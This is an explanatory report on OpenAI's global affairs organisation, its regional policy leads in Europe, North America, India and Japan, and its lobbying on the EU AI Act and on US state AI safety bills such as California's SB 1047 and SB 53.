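# OpenAI's regional policy leads in Europe, North America, India and Japan

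## How OpenAI organises its dealings with governments

OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT, has a global affairs team that handles public policy, lobbying and relations with governments. The team works through regional policy leads, each of whom runs the company's dealings with the governments of one country or a group of countries. Their titles and territories vary. One lead covered Europe and the Middle East, another covers the United States and Canada, and India had its own lead more than a year before OpenAI opened an office there.

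OpenAI's regional policy leads deal with very different lawmakers. The European Union passed a general AI law, the EU AI Act, in 2024, and its requirements take effect in stages. US states have moved faster than Congress to regulate AI, while India and Japan have preferred lighter rules. Two of OpenAI's four best-known representatives in these places left their policy posts in 2026.

| Person | Region | Title | Start | Present post |
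|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandro Gianella | Europe and the Middle East | Head of Europe and Middle East Policy and Partnerships | 2023 | Left the policy post by March 2026 |
| Chan Park | United States and Canada | Head of US and Canada Policy and Partnerships | 2023 | Same post |
| Pragya Misra | India | Head of strategy and global affairs, India | April 2024 | Head of Business Development, India and South Asia (announced 17 November 2026) |
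| Tadao Nagasaki | Japan | President, OpenAI Japan | April 2024 | Same post |

Rediff's *Pragya Misra To Lead OpenAI's Business Development In India* (2026) gives Misra's dates and new title. A month earlier, Rediff had called her head of public policy and strategy for India in *OpenAI India Head On How AI Is Moving Beyond Experiments* (2026), so the exact wording of a title depends a little on the report.

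Unlike the other regional leads, Nagasaki holds a mainly commercial post. He runs OpenAI's Japanese business and meets officials as the head of a local company would. OpenAI advertised the policy job in Tokyo separately, as *Japan Policy & Partnerships Lead*, and placed it in its public policy team.

### What a regional policy lead does

The fullest public account of the work is in OpenAI's job adverts. They describe the duties fairly concretely, though in the flattering tone typical of recruitment. They show what the company wanted from a post, which may differ from what the holder did.

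Meeting officials is a priority for OpenAI's regional policy leads. In early October 2025, the company advertised for a *Head of EMEA, Global Affairs*, covering Europe, the Middle East and Africa. It wanted someone with at least 15 years' experience to build relationships with heads of state, ministers, regulators and multilateral institutions, and to lead policy staff in several countries. The daily tasks of the more junior *EU Policy and Partnerships Lead*, based in Brussels, include drafting policy documents and preparing the company's leaders for their own meetings with officials.

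Regional leads also work on legislation. OpenAI wanted its *EU Policy & Partnerships Manager*, also based in Brussels, to have experience reviewing draft legal text, developing positions on it and supporting negotiations. Its *Head of APAC Growth Markets, Global Affairs*, based in Singapore, is to track and shape bills on safety, privacy, competition, digital infrastructure and frontier AI, meaning the most capable models of the day. Answering government consultations is part of this work, but the response may not carry the regional lead's name. When the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy collected proposals for a national AI plan in early 2025, the head of the global affairs team, Chris Lehane (2025), sent OpenAI's reply in his own name. Many of the company's positions reach governments this way, so it would be a mistake to credit them to whoever was the regional lead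 at the time.

The job adverts include a lot of partnership work as well as lobbying. The EMEA head was to run campaigns with governments, universities, industry and civil society, and to support OpenAI for Countries, the company's programme of partnerships with national governments. The *Head of Asia-Pacific, Global Affairs* role also includes delivering computing and AI infrastructure projects. The *South America Lead, Global Affairs (Sao Paulo)* is to work with commercial staff to help businesses and public bodies adopt OpenAI's tools. A ministry that buys ChatGPT licences may therefore have first met OpenAI through the company's policy team, which also wants to influence that ministry's rules.

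Regional leads also report back to headquarters. The South America lead writes memos, updates and recommendations for executives, and must make sure South American views inform the company's global work on safety and deployment. The EMEA head advises executives on political risk and on what position to take. It is harder to tell how much freedom the regions have. OpenAI wanted a Japan lead who could "own" the local strategy with little daily oversight, ideally someone who had already been a "team of one" in a market. At the time, the company described itself as small and flat. In the later adverts for Europe and Asia, the regional head sets a strategy in line with global priorities.

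### The chain of command

Lehane leads the global affairs team. He was chief global affairs officer by March 2025, when Axios (2025) interviewed him about policy under the second Trump administration, and he still held the title in November 2026. His work goes well beyond regulation. That month he wrote a memo on five questions about AI that US presidential candidates would have to answer, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *OpenAI's policy chief sets five AI tests for 2028*. He also ran OpenAI's communications after the previous chief left in January 2026. Jill Hazelbaker, formerly president of Uber, is now taking over communications. She was due to start in early December and reports to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI hires Uber President Jill Hazelbaker to lead communications*. Her remit covers reputation, the corporate brand and social media, according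 to Constantin (2026) in *'Most profound shift of our lifetime'*. Neither reporter mentioned government relations moving away from Lehane.

Ann O'Leary joined OpenAI in January 2026 as vice president of global policy. Jenner & Block, her former law firm, announced the move in *Ann O'Leary, Senior Government and Public Policy Litigation Leader, Joins OpenAI*, and described the role as newly created and responsible for the company's policy efforts worldwide. The evidence does not establish that the regional leads report to O'Leary or that she reports to Lehane. In the adverts for Europe and for Asia-Pacific, the regional heads report to a "VP of Global Affairs", which is not O'Leary's title, and OpenAI posted the European advert about three months before she arrived. Jenner & Block did not name her superior or the people who report to her.

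Reporting lines are clearer at the lower levels. According to OpenAI's *Head of U.S. State Policy and Partnerships* (2026), posted on 2 January, the state policy head reports to the Head of US and Canada Policy and Partnerships, which is Park's role. In Brussels, the policy manager reports to the EU lead, who reports to a Head of European Policy and Partnerships. The European arrangement has since changed at the top. People Matters' *OpenAI appoints Tom Duff Gordon to lead EMEA policy* reported his appointment as vice president and head of EMEA policy.

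Lehane does not oversee all of OpenAI's policy work. In June 2026 the company announced that Dean Ball, who had written much of President Trump's AI Action Plan as a White House adviser, would run a new team, Strategic Futures, from 6 July. The team studies the risks of frontier AI, its effects on jobs and the relations between laboratories, governments and society. Ball reports to Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI hires Trump's AI architect and Google's Shazeer*). Governments also have other contacts at OpenAI. George Osborne, the former British chancellor, joined as managing director and head of OpenAI for Countries, as exchange4media reported. On 2 November 2026 OpenAI named Dan Driscoll, the former US Army secretary, as senior counselor for national security modernization, focusing particularly on US allies. A minister's contact at OpenAI may therefore be someone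 other than the regional policy lead, especially on data centres or defence.

### The managing directors

In 2026 OpenAI also appointed business heads for its large foreign regions. It announced Kiran Mani as managing director for Asia-Pacific in March, and Mani started in the week of 12 June, according to exchange4media's *Here's to building the future for people across APAC* (2026). Mani works from Singapore, reports to Kwon and oversees business strategy, partnerships and market expansion in a region that includes India and Japan, according to Business Today's *Who is Kiran Mani, OpenAI's new APAC head and former JioHotstar CEO* (2026). On 22 April OpenAI announced Emmanuel Marill, from Airbnb, as its first managing director for Europe, the Middle East and Africa. Marill is the company's top executive in that region and is based in Paris, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Poaches Airbnb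 Executive as First EMEA Managing Director* (2026). Marill also reports to Kwon, according to Dan-Awoh's *OpenAI appoints Emmanuel Marill as first Managing Director EMEA* (2026).

A managing director is responsible for growth in users, business customers, partnerships and offices, while a policy lead handles legislation and relations with lawmakers. According to the job adverts, the European and Asian policy heads sit on the regional leadership team, so they are meant to meet the managing director regularly, but they report to the VP of Global Affairs.

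The Next Web's *OpenAI hires Meta's Sandhya Devanathan to lead Southeast Asia and Australia* interprets the new structure as giving Asia "country managers with revenue to find" and Europe a legal entity and a policy team. This reading rests on appointments. Within about six months, OpenAI announced Mani for the whole region, Prabhjeet Singh for India and Devanathan for Southeast Asia and Australia. It also named Indonesia and the Philippines among its ten largest markets by ChatGPT users, but no European country. In Europe, it was enlarging its Dublin office and had opened another in Brussels, close to EU rule-makers.

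The reading leaves out Marill, who was appointed within the same six months. OpenAI had commercial reasons to appoint him. Marketing Edge reported that weekly ChatGPT users in his region had grown by 70 per cent in a year, with Germany, France, Britain and Spain among the top markets. The Next Web itself reported that the Dublin expansion, from just over 100 staff towards 350, is for engineering and support roles, which is hard to reconcile with a Europe chosen "for the paperwork". Asia also had a senior policy executive, Sanghyun Lee, who joined in April 2026 to lead government engagement across Australia, Japan, Korea, India and Southeast Asia. He was leaving after six months, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI's Singapore-based APAC policy head leaving job after 6 months, source says* (2026).

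OpenAI has both commercial and policy staff in Asia and Europe, but in Asia the commercial executives hold more of the policy brief. It has put managing directors or their equivalents over parts of Asia and given them some of the government work. The Pioneer's *Meta India Head Sandhya Devanathan to Join OpenAI as APAC Vice President* (2026) reports that Devanathan's responsibilities include regulatory engagement alongside consumer growth and enterprise sales, and *OpenAI Hires Uber's Prabhjeet Singh as India MD* (2026) reports the same of Singh's. Both executives report to Mani. The accounts of Marill's appointment mention no regulatory duties, and Brussels has had its own hierarchy of policy specialists. Lee's departure and Misra's move to business development shift the balance in Asia further towards the commercial side.

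### The June 2026 policy agenda

The regional teams represent a common position. In its public policy agenda of 3 June, OpenAI (2026) set out five broad principles and its priorities in six areas: frontier safety, the safety of young people, education, work, deepfakes, and the infrastructure and energy that AI needs. It said the list was not exhaustive and that it expected its priorities to change.

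Frontier safety gets the most detailed treatment. OpenAI backs California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which centre on public reporting of catastrophic risks and safety incidents, protection for whistleblowers and enforceable duties for developers. It wants Congress to create a similar federal framework that would require the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to evaluate the most capable models and monitor progress towards self-improving AI. With that framework in place, OpenAI supports letting federal law override, or preempt, state laws that address the same frontier risks. OpenAI's companion paper, *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), adds a plan for resilience across the federal government. The support for matching state laws fits what Lehane calls "reverse federalism", a phrase explained in Axios' *OpenAI expands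 policy team amid legislative headwinds* (2026), which reported three new state policy hires.

Several of these commitments are specific enough to test. The preemption clause is the best of them because it contains a condition and a limit. OpenAI would contradict the clause if it lobbied for a federal override before a comprehensive framework existed, or for one that displaced state laws on other subjects. Its support for the three named state measures can be compared with the changes its lobbyists asked legislators to make to them. Its support for compulsory CAISI evaluations can also be compared with its lobbying. Lehane (2026) restated that support in September, in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, as a push for mandatory national safety requirements.

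The agenda is also fairly specific about young people. OpenAI endorses independent audits, regular risk assessments, limits on targeted advertising to minors and restrictions on the sale of their data, and anyone can compare these positions with the bills it supports and with its own products. On energy, it promises to cover its own costs so that its operations do not raise electricity prices. Anyone can check what it pays against utility tariffs, but it is harder to establish whether a data centre raised household bills. OpenAI also wrote that every site in Stargate, its data-centre programme, has a plan developed in consultation with the local community, which residents can check.

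Much of the rest is too vague to hold OpenAI to. OpenAI promises to resist the concentration of power but doesn't specify what would break that promise, and an agenda only "contemplates" the more ambitious economic ideas, such as public wealth funds and tax modernization.

Two days before the agenda came out, OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) accepted a responsibility to be clear about the company's positions and how it advocates for them. Any test of that commitment should cover more than published papers, since OpenAI's *Our approach to public policy* also lists direct lobbying, trade memberships and political action committees. Tech Policy Press' *The Doublespeak in OpenAI's Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* had already compared the company's April 2026 economic proposals with its lobbying record and found a "deep chasm". However, it also drew on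 lobbying by Microsoft, OpenAI's close partner, which makes it weaker evidence of what OpenAI itself did.

OpenAI's common position, set out in its published agenda, offers little guidance to policy leads outside the United States. In it, OpenAI states that it was the first US company to sign the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that developers can follow to show they meet the EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. The company also mentions a voluntary agreement with Britain's AI Security Institute. It does not mention India, Japan, copyright or data residency (storing customers' data in their own country), so regional leads have to rely on other sources for those subjects.

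## Europe: Sandro Gianella, his successor and the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act applies to any company that puts a model on the European market, wherever the company is based. OpenAI began lobbying over the draft in 2022, the year before Sandro Gianella joined, and was still explaining how it complied after Tom Duff Gordon replaced him. It stated almost all of its positions on the Act in the company's name or in the names of its senior executives. Gianella's recorded remarks are few and mostly about other subjects.

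### Gianella and Duff Gordon

Gianella studied international relations in Toronto and public policy at the Hertie School in Berlin. Early in his career he analysed the G7 and G20 summits for the G20 Research Group and the Heinrich Böll Foundation. He later worked on technology regulation at Google, then built and led the policy team for Europe, the Middle East and Africa at Stripe, the payments company, according to AIDAQ's *Sandro Gianella*, a speaker biography for a Berlin event. He joined OpenAI in mid-2023. Outside OpenAI, he advised growing European firms on regulation through a network run by Atomico, a venture capital firm. OpenAI often argues for simpler rules on behalf of such firms.

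Sandro Gianella's territory seems to have grown. In late 2023 he appeared at Slush, a start-up conference in Helsinki, as head of policy and partnerships for Europe. By June 2025 his team also covered the Middle East and Central Asia, according to the Internet Governance Forum's *IGF 2025 HL Session III* (2025). By March 2026 he had moved to International Strategy and Operations.

Duff Gordon joined that spring from Coinbase, the American cryptocurrency exchange, after nearly four years as its vice president of international policy. A Coinbase spokesperson confirmed the move to TokenPost for its article *Tom Duff Gordon Leaves Coinbase to Join OpenAI*. At Coinbase he dealt with policymakers in most of the world outside the United States. Before that he was head of public policy for Europe and the UK at Credit Suisse and chaired its global policy committee, according to his biography for the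 Singapore FinTech Festival. TokenPost calls him a banker in those years, which is a little misleading because he oversaw government relations and regulatory policy at the bank, according to The Block's *Tom Duff Gordon*. The same profile says he had earlier been a consultant at Accenture and then worked in Credit Suisse's investment banking strategy group.

Duff Gordon's background is in financial regulation, while Gianella's is mostly in technology. It is too early to say whether this difference has changed what OpenAI asks for. In the LinkedIn post announcing his move, which People Matters quoted, Duff Gordon wrote that policy must keep pace with the technology and that "we must be clear-eyed about the risks". Almost any technology company could agree with that. He shares responsibility for the region with Marill, its managing director.

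### What the Act requires of OpenAI

The Act sorts most AI systems by risk. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and puts heavy duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that select job applicants or decide school admissions. Most other systems face only light transparency rules. General-purpose AI (GPAI) models don't fit this scheme well, because the same model can write a poem or screen CVs, so the Act gives their developers a separate set of duties.

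OpenAI's *A Primer on the EU AI Act* (2024) lists four duties that apply to every GPAI provider, meaning a company that develops such a model and puts it on the market:

1. Write detailed technical documentation of the model and give it to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, on request.
2. Write separate documentation for the businesses that build products on the model. A firm that turns a GPT model into a recruitment tool may have high-risk duties of its own, and it needs to know what the model can and can't do.
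3. Adopt a policy for respecting EU copyright law.
4. Provide a summary of the content used to train the model.

The Act places extra duties on providers of the most capable models, which it classes as having "systemic risk". *General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) Models and GPAI Models with Systemic Risk* (Smith, Stanley and colleagues, 2024) describes these as a narrower group within the GPAI category. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. The provider must then notify the Commission, test the model for systemic risks and reduce any it finds. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model and its hardware from attack.

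The Act leaves many details open, such as how thorough a model evaluation has to be. The Code of Practice fills them in, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in another way that it meets its duties under the Act.

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and the GPAI duties began on 2 August 2025. Providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission could not enforce the GPAI duties, including with fines, until 2 August 2026. The original Act also set August 2026 as the start of most high-risk duties, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them in a package meant to simplify EU digital law.

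### The 2022 White Paper

OpenAI first met with Commission officials in Brussels in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT came out. Perrigo (2023) obtained the official record of the meeting through freedom of information requests for the Time magazine article *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*. Three OpenAI employees told the officials they worried the Act would class general-purpose systems as high-risk by default. A Commission source told Perrigo, "OpenAI did not tell us what good regulation should look like."

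OpenAI gave the details that September in a seven-page White Paper sent to officials at the Commission and the Council, which represents the member states. The company made four main requests and offered replacement wording for several of them.

OpenAI's most important proposal concerned an exemption in the Council's draft. A provider could avoid the high-risk duties by ruling out high-risk uses in its instructions, but it lost the exemption if it had "sufficient reasons" to think the system might be misused. OpenAI objected that this rewarded providers for not looking for misuse, since those that never looked would never have such reasons. It proposed exempting providers that ruled out high-risk uses, checked periodically for possible misuse and took reasonable steps against it. The objection is a good one, but the proposal is weaker because its wording did not provide for anyone outside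 the company to judge whether the steps were reasonable.

OpenAI also opposed a clause in the European Parliament's draft that would have made a system high-risk if it generated text that people could mistake for human writing. GPT-3 could do that, so the clause would have classified the whole model as high-risk. OpenAI wanted lawmakers to rely on the Act's disclosure rules instead, for example by requiring watermarks.

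OpenAI's other two requests were narrower. Under the draft, a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system required a new conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. OpenAI wanted to exempt changes made for safety, such as a quick update against new forms of hate speech, and accepted that providers should withdraw a change that proved harmful. It also wanted the high-risk categories for education and employment to cover systems that make decisions about people, but not those that help a teacher draft exam questions or a recruiter write a job advert.

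| Subject | What OpenAI asked for in 2022 | What the Act became |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose systems | Exemption from high-risk duties for providers that exclude risky uses and guard against misuse | Separate, lighter duties for GPAI models, with extra ones for systemic risk |
| Realistic generated content | No high-risk label; rely on disclosure | Disclosure and labelling duties |
| Safety updates | No new assessment for changes that reduce risk | No general exemption for safety changes; exemption for changes planned in the first assessment |
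| Education and hiring | Cover only systems with a material effect on people's opportunities | Both areas stay high-risk, with an exemption for systems that do not materially influence decisions |

Sarah Chander of the campaign group European Digital Rights told Perrigo, "They got what they asked for." She thought OpenAI had used talk of public benefit to hide its financial interest in weaker rules. Daniel Leufer of Access Now, a digital rights organisation, summed up the White Paper as "trust us to self-regulate". He complained that the company boasted of its safety measures but resisted making them a legal minimum.

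OpenAI replied that policymakers had asked for its views, that it had described how it deployed systems like GPT-3 safely, and that it supported the EU's goal of safe AI. A spokesperson also told Perrigo that the company had backed the late addition of a separate category for "foundation models", the forerunner of the GPAI rules.

The critics are right about the direction of the lobbying, and on most points the law did end up close to what OpenAI wanted. It is harder to establish whether OpenAI caused this, because Google and Microsoft, both much larger lobbying forces, had argued along similar lines. Leufer's complaint also needs some qualification, because OpenAI's wording would have made regular misuse checks a legal condition of the exemption. But the final Act also requires a copyright policy, a training-data summary and, for the largest models, testing for systemic risk, none of which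 OpenAI had requested in the White Paper.

### From the White Paper to the Code of Practice

ChatGPT changed the negotiations over the AI Act. Its popularity surprised EU legislators, according to *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024), and OpenAI became one of the companies the law most obviously concerned. In March 2023, OpenAI staff showed the Commission how ChatGPT's safety features worked. In May, the chief executive, Sam Altman, warned that OpenAI could "cease operating" in the EU if it could not comply, according to *OpenAI Could Quit Europe Over New AI Rules, CEO Altman Warns* (Perrigo, 2023). Within days, he said the company had no plans to leave.

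Gianella joined at about this point, when the Parliament, the Council and the Commission still had to agree on a final text. By November the talks had stalled over how far companies should regulate themselves. Fortune (2023) reported that France, Germany and Italy jointly backed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's two lead negotiators, cited the OpenAI board's recent sacking of Altman as a reason not to depend on voluntary agreements with "visionary leaders". The final Act was closer to Benifei's position, since it made the duties binding and left codes as a way to show compliance. The three governments' intervention also complicates the claim that industry weakened the Act, because some of the strongest pressure for lighter rules on models came from member states.

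There is very little evidence of what Gianella himself argued in those months. At Slush he discussed AI regulation with a Commission adviser and the head of Silo AI, a Finnish company. An AI note-taker produced the summary of the discussion in Pitkälä (2023), *Policymakers x Founders*. The summary includes two opposing worries, that a badly drafted Act would burden small firms and that a lack of rules would deter investment, but attributes neither to a particular speaker.

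Once the Act had passed, OpenAI combined promises to comply with requests to lighten the rules. In September 2024 it signed the three core commitments of the AI Pact, a voluntary scheme for companies preparing for the law. It promised to adopt an AI governance strategy, to map its high-risk systems as far as feasible and to improve its staff's understanding of AI. A week later, the consultancy GC Germany registered to lobby for OpenAI's Irish subsidiary on Germany's implementation of the Act. The Bundestag's *Umsetzung des EU AI Acts (2024/1689) in nationale Gesetzgebung* (2025) gives the aim as "innovative and competitive" AI regulation. The firm contacts members of parliament, their staff and ministry officials on OpenAI's behalf, so some of the lobbying in Gianella's region went through outsiders.

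Lehane, at headquarters, made the bluntest request. In OpenAI's first EU Economic Blueprint, he called on EU policymakers to "reset and rethink their current approach to regulating AI", according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Calls on EU to Review, Simplify AI Rules*. OpenAI wanted the EU to keep the rules that helped AI grow and revise the rest.

### Gianella at the Internet Governance Forum

The fullest record of Gianella speaking for OpenAI dates from 25 June 2025, about two weeks before the company announced that it would sign the Code. He gave a speech and joined a panel on AI and jobs at the Internet Governance Forum, a UN gathering held that year in Lillestrøm, Norway. The quotations here come from the forum's official captions in *IGF 2025* (2025), which may contain small errors.

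Gianella's main claim was that AI at that time offered "task level automation, not job level automation". His example was radiology, where AI helps detect cancer earlier but hospitals still need radiologists, who can now see more patients. He asked governments to give everyone access to AI tools, spend more on science education and retrain workers through apprenticeships and vocational courses. He praised Estonia for bringing AI into schools. He also promoted OpenAI's training platform, which he said had reached 1.4 million people.

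Gianella avoided the argument over regulation going on around him. Jennifer Bacchus of the US State Department warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry and complained about European rules that burdened American companies. Juha Heikkilä, an adviser at the Commission, defended the EU's approach, saying it called for intervention only where necessary. Gianella said society had to "get the balance right on safety, on access, and on innovation" and did not discuss the AI Act.

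The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt posed the hardest challenge, arguing that AI companies had built valuable products from people's work without asking or paying them. His criticism relates directly to the Act's copyright and training-data duties. Asked by the moderator to respond, Gianella said there was still "a lot of joint learning" to do about the right balance of economic value, then moved on to access and education. He made no commitment on consent or payment. His careful answer was useful to a company with an important decision pending in Brussels, but it reveals little about what he was telling officials in private. AIDAQ also lists him on a 2025 panel in Berlin about the Code and systemic risk, which was much closer to his job.

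### Signing the Code

The Act called for a finished Code by May 2025, but the final text came out in July. OpenAI announced on 11 July that it would sign if the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, approved the text. It also said that it had taken part in the drafting alongside independent experts, civil society and other companies. Its announcements do not include the changes it sought, so they provide no equivalent of the 2022 White Paper to compare with the final Code. This makes it harder to assess the charge that industry watered down the Code.

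OpenAI set out what it wanted next in *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe*. It complained that regulation had too often been the focus in Europe and said it was time to "flip the script". It wanted compliance to be as simple as possible for start-ups and smaller businesses. It also asked the EU to examine how its rules affected the supply of AI's "raw materials", including energy and training data. The request about training data is delicate because the rules that most affect its supply are those on copyright and privacy.

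OpenAI used the same announcement to launch a European sales drive. It expressed interest in joining consortia for the EU's planned "AI gigafactories", offered to help governments raise start-up funds and promoted its education work in Estonia. OpenAI was seeking public contracts across Europe, which gave it a good commercial reason to sign.

OpenAI also promised a policy hackathon in Brussels that September, which led to a report called *Hacktivate AI*. *Hacktivate AI* proposed, among other ideas, a grace period until 2030 in which small and medium-sized firms could experiment with AI before all of the Act's requirements applied to them. The Decoder pointed out that this would also bring more customers to companies that sell AI tools. That seems right, since OpenAI's customers would have fewer reasons to hesitate, though its own GPAI duties would stay the same. In January, OpenAI (2026)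 published a second economic blueprint, which again put adoption first and cited a European Investment Bank finding that AI was already raising labour productivity in Europe by about 4 per cent.

### Compliance and the Paris Call

On 31 July 2026, two days before the Commission's enforcement powers began, OpenAI published an account of how it meets the Act. Daws (2026) noted the approaching enforcement in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*. Duff Gordon held the regional post by then, but the account is in the company's name.

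*Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) cites OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its internal procedure for identifying and managing serious risks from its models, and a newer Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its practices match the Code. It also cites outside testing, OpenAI's published reports on new models and its work with the American and British government AI institutes. This shows that OpenAI has procedures covering the main duties, but it is weaker evidence that they work, because the company is describing itself and gives no results from an outside check. Customers who need model documentation, and anyone with a complaint under the Code's copyright chapter, can use a reporting form on OpenAI's help pages.

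OpenAI had also endorsed a second code, on the transparency of AI-generated content. This returns to its argument from 2022, when it asked lawmakers to drop the high-risk label for realistic generated text and images and rely on disclosure. It now attaches information about origin to its images, along with a watermark that can survive if that information is lost, and it is extending these measures to audio. It was still "working to expand" them to text, so the safeguard it had offered in place of stricter rules remained incomplete nearly four years later.

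The July statement repeats the request for "pragmatic, proportionate and risk-based" rules. Soon afterwards, OpenAI called for binding national safety requirements in the United States. Euronews' *OpenAI makes U-turn and calls for binding national AI safety rules* (2026) covered the change in September. Europe already had binding requirements and was considering more. Axios (2026) reported that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said that month the EU was working on a framework for testing models before their release and for giving trusted partners access to them.

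On 9 November 2026 OpenAI joined nine other companies and six countries, including France and Canada, in signing the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, as The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). Within the EU, this adds little to OpenAI's existing duties under the Act, which requires it to evaluate its most capable models and report serious incidents. The Commission can now fine it for failing to do so. The Call could matter more in countries without such a law, although the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

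## United States and Canada: Chan Park and the change in OpenAI's position

The United States has no equivalent of the EU AI Act, and most of its binding rules on frontier AI come from the states. OpenAI opposed California's main AI safety bill in 2024, but in 2026 it asked the state to strengthen the law that followed. Chan Park was OpenAI's regional policy lead during these years, but more senior colleagues signed the company's letters and gave the interviews.

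### Park and the growth of the lobbying team

Before joining OpenAI, Park was senior director of congressional affairs at Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. Bloomberg Law reported that Park joined OpenAI in October 2023 and registered as its only in-house lobbyist. OpenAI had not lobbied Congress before that quarter. It also hired two outside firms, DLA Piper in October and Akin Gump in November. Akin's team included a former chief counsel to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader.

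OpenAI opened its first Washington lobbying office, the Workshop, a few blocks from the White House in May 2026, according to Common Dreams. By then much of the work was in state capitals. The three state hires Axios reported in September have ties to both parties. Jessica Schumer, Senator Chuck Schumer's daughter and previously Amazon's policy lead in New York, covers the Northeast. Caulder Harvill-Childs, a Republican who came from Meta and once worked for the speaker of Georgia's House, covers the Southeast. Thomas MacLellan, who has worked on cyber and public policy for more than twenty years, handles state cyber defence. OpenAI's head of state policy reports to Park's post, so these three probably work under Park.

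Little public evidence shows what Park personally argued. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, signed OpenAI's letter against the 2024 California bill. Chris Lehane, who heads global affairs, signed the main requests of 2025 and 2026. Ann O'Leary, the vice president of global policy, negotiated over a California chatbot law and wrote to the Canadian government.

### OpenAI's requests, 2024 to 2026

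| Date | What OpenAI wanted | Reason it gave | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Defeat of California's SB 1047 | Frontier AI is a federal matter; state rules would drive companies away | Governor vetoed the bill |
| March 2025 | Voluntary federal testing, with protection from state frontier laws | State rules would help China | Congress passed no such protection |
| August 2025 | California to accept EU or federal commitments as compliance | Avoiding duplicate rules | SB 53 became law in September |
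| Late 2025 | New York's RAISE Act to follow California's model | Avoiding a patchwork of state laws | New York passed a similar law |
| May 2026 | Illinois to pass SB 315, including outside audits | Matching state laws can form a national standard | Illinois enacted it |
| September 2026 | Mandatory national rules and four more California bills | A jump in capabilities | No federal framework yet; governor signed at least some of the state bills |

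SB 1047 would have made developers of the most advanced models write plans for preventing catastrophes and submit them to California's attorney general. The attorney general could have held developers liable for harm or imminent threats to public safety, and developers would have needed a way to shut their models down, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

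In its letter, OpenAI (2024) argued that chemical, biological and nuclear risks were matters of national security, which federal agencies had the expertise to handle. It warned that the bill might push engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. It accepted a role for the states on narrower subjects, such as bias in hiring and deepfakes, and cited three bills in Congress that it supported, one of which would have given the federal AI Safety Institute a basis in law.

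Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 1047, replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", as quoted in Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). That is nearly right, although OpenAI does object in its letter to giving enforcement to the attorney general and a new state board. It does not argue there that the safety plans themselves would be unworkable or useless.

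The governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. OpenAI got the result it wanted, but Newsom (2024) rejected its main reason. He disagreed with those who saw no role for California in national security risks from AI, and wrote that a "California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing. He objected instead that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it applied regardless of whether a model was used in a high-risk setting.

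OpenAI then sought federal protection from state AI rules. In the March 2025 reply to the White House, Lehane proposed a voluntary partnership between AI companies and the Commerce Department. Participating companies would share information about their models' risks and capabilities. In return, they would receive classified threat intelligence, an easier route to government contracts and protection from state rules on frontier model security, for which he gave SB 1047 as the example. He argued that states could enforce their laws more easily against American companies than Chinese ones, and counted 781 AI bills proposed in the states that year. In Axios' *Chris Lehane on OpenAI's policy strategy for new Trump era* (2025), he said state lawmakers were treating AI like social media when it was more like electricity.

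This would have replaced binding state duties with a voluntary arrangement for companies. It also depended on Congress, since only an act of Congress can preempt state law, as Lehane acknowledged in a footnote. When Republicans in Congress proposed a moratorium on state AI laws, Lehane wrote on LinkedIn that OpenAI supported "the goal of a strong, national approach" and would take direction from Congress. Forlini (2026), in *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift*, read this as strongly suggesting support for the moratorium, though Lehane did not explicitly endorse it.

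### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

California tried again in 2025 with SB 53, which relied on disclosure. It requires AI companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also report serious incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

In his letter of 11 August, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025) suggested that California treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the EU's Code of Practice or a safety agreement with a US federal agency. The letter does not name SB 53, and OpenAI did not publicly ask Newsom to reject the bill. OpenAI had already announced that it would sign the Code and had agreed to let CAISI, the federal testing centre, evaluate its models, so under this proposal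 it would probably have met California's requirements without doing anything new. Lehane also asked the state to exempt start-ups and warned against an AI version of California's environmental review law, which he used as an example of regulation that holds the state back.

Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, supported SB 53. A California State Assembly analysis listed it among the bill's supporters and listed several business and technology associations as opposed, either outright or unless the bill was changed.

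In Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* (20 May 2026), Nathan Calvin accused OpenAI of working consistently to weaken SB 53 and SB 1047. Calvin is general counsel of Encode, an AI safety group that sponsored SB 53. He also said the company had weakened New York's RAISE Act by pressing Governor Kathy Hochul to align it with California's law. OpenAI had subpoenaed him in 2025 over his work on SB 53.

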